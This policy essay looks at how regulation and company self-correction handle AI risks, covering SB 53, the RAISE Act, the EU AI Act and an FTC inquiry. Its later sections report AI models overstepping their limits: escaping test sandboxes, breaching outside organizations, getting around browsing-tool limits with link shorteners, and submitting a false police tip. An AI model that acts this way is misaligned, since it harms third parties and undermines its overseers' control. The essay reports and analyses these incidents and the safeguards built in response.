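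California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. In the invented example above, even if a fine of that size were certain, it would raise the company's expected cost only from $6 million to $7 million, still below the $10 million gain. A real fine might also bring bad publicity and lawsuits, so it could deter a company more than the amount alone would. The law doesn't require a state official to approve a model before its release.

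New York's legislature originally went further, with a bill that would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. The version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that prohibition and followed California's approach more closely. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it cannot yet have changed a launch.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal check on the most powerful models. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce what the law calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise to decide whether those risks are acceptable before they release a model, and to send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. The legal duties began in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them by fining developers or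 ordering them to restrict or withdraw a model.

The company still makes the first judgment about what is acceptable, and the Commission does not have to approve the model before release. The code also concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and few of the walk-backs of 2025 and 2026 were about those dangers. The Act separately requires labels on AI-generated content, a duty that Stan reported would apply from August 2, 2026. Labels can show people that a picture is fake, but they do not prevent anyone from making it.

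Review before launch would have a serious drawback if it also slowed urgent repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A law on chatbots could likewise let a company withdraw a feature or return to an earlier version at once, while requiring a review before it adds a new risk.

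### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began investigating AI companies in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency confirmed the inquiry on September 30, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In the preceding months, companies had disclosed that their AI agents exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites.

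In mid-October the FTC sent both companies 50-page demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name the companies.

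The FTC has authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. A company that promises a safeguard and does not provide it may have deceived its customers, so the inquiry could make safety commitments more reliable. It could also make them vaguer, because a company that promises less is less exposed to a deception claim. To prove unfairness, the agency must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation under this authority, but it can obtain an order that lasts for years and seek penalties if the company violates it.

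The documents the FTC obtains may be as valuable as any order it issues. Its inquiry, like New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, can uncover internal warnings that journalists cannot force companies to release. But the FTC does not have to publish what it finds, and many investigations end without charges.

There is no public evidence that the inquiry has changed a launch. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how the company designs its models. OpenAI delayed its newest model in the last week of September over safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The inquiry was already under way and may have made OpenAI more careful, but the intrusions by OpenAI's agents had also given the company ample reason to worry.

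An agency that investigates after the fact can also choose its targets unfairly. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. The concern is reasonable, given that the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for its contract limits. But the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, so the evidence of unequal treatment is limited. A review that every large developer must pass before launch would leave officials less room to single one out, although they could still apply it unevenly.

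### Anthropic's investigation of its own tests

Some corrections begin inside a company, before the public knows anything went wrong. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Anthropic checked its own tests. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that the company examined 141,006 evaluation runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

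The search had missed a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other case of similar or greater severity. All four intrusions occurred in tests built by the same partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

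Anthropic found the fourth case when it did because it was preparing evidence for an outsider, though it might eventually have found the case by itself. This is a good argument for outside review even when a company is investigating in good faith.

One of Anthropic's corrections was a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic also paused some training and moved teams to other work until they met security requirements, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing some work, but neither was stopping.

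On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a less severe group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact." That assessment is hard to check because Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

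Philadelphia's police department did speak publicly about its case. On July 18, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and that Claude filled in a form there saying it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

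Anthropic told the police on October 7. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, although the full interval was 81 days, or nearly three months. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also reported their complaint that the company had not informed them for months. A false tip can waste detectives' time and give a grieving family false hope, though it may seem minor beside a network intrusion.

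Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This went further than most walk-backs, since the company could have blocked police websites and continued the evaluations. Anthropic also said it was changing Claude's training to reduce what it called "persistence," the tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping.

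The suspension protects outsiders from the tests but may make the tests less realistic. A model can behave differently on a copy of the web than on the real one, so some faults that live tests would have exposed may now appear only after release. Anthropic will need good simulations to avoid shifting that risk to its users. The incidents also complicate the case for more testing before launch, because the police in Philadelphia encountered Claude through a test they had not agreed to join.

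Public criticism could not have started this correction, because the tip was in a spam folder and the police had no reason to suspect that a model had written it. Only Anthropic's records could reveal the connection, and the company deserves credit for looking and for telling the people affected.

The new state laws would probably not have sped this up. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both periods begin only once the developer knows or has reason to believe one has occurred, and both laws are aimed at much graver events. A rule requiring companies to search their test records every week and notify anyone whose systems a model had misused would have helped the police in Philadelphia more.
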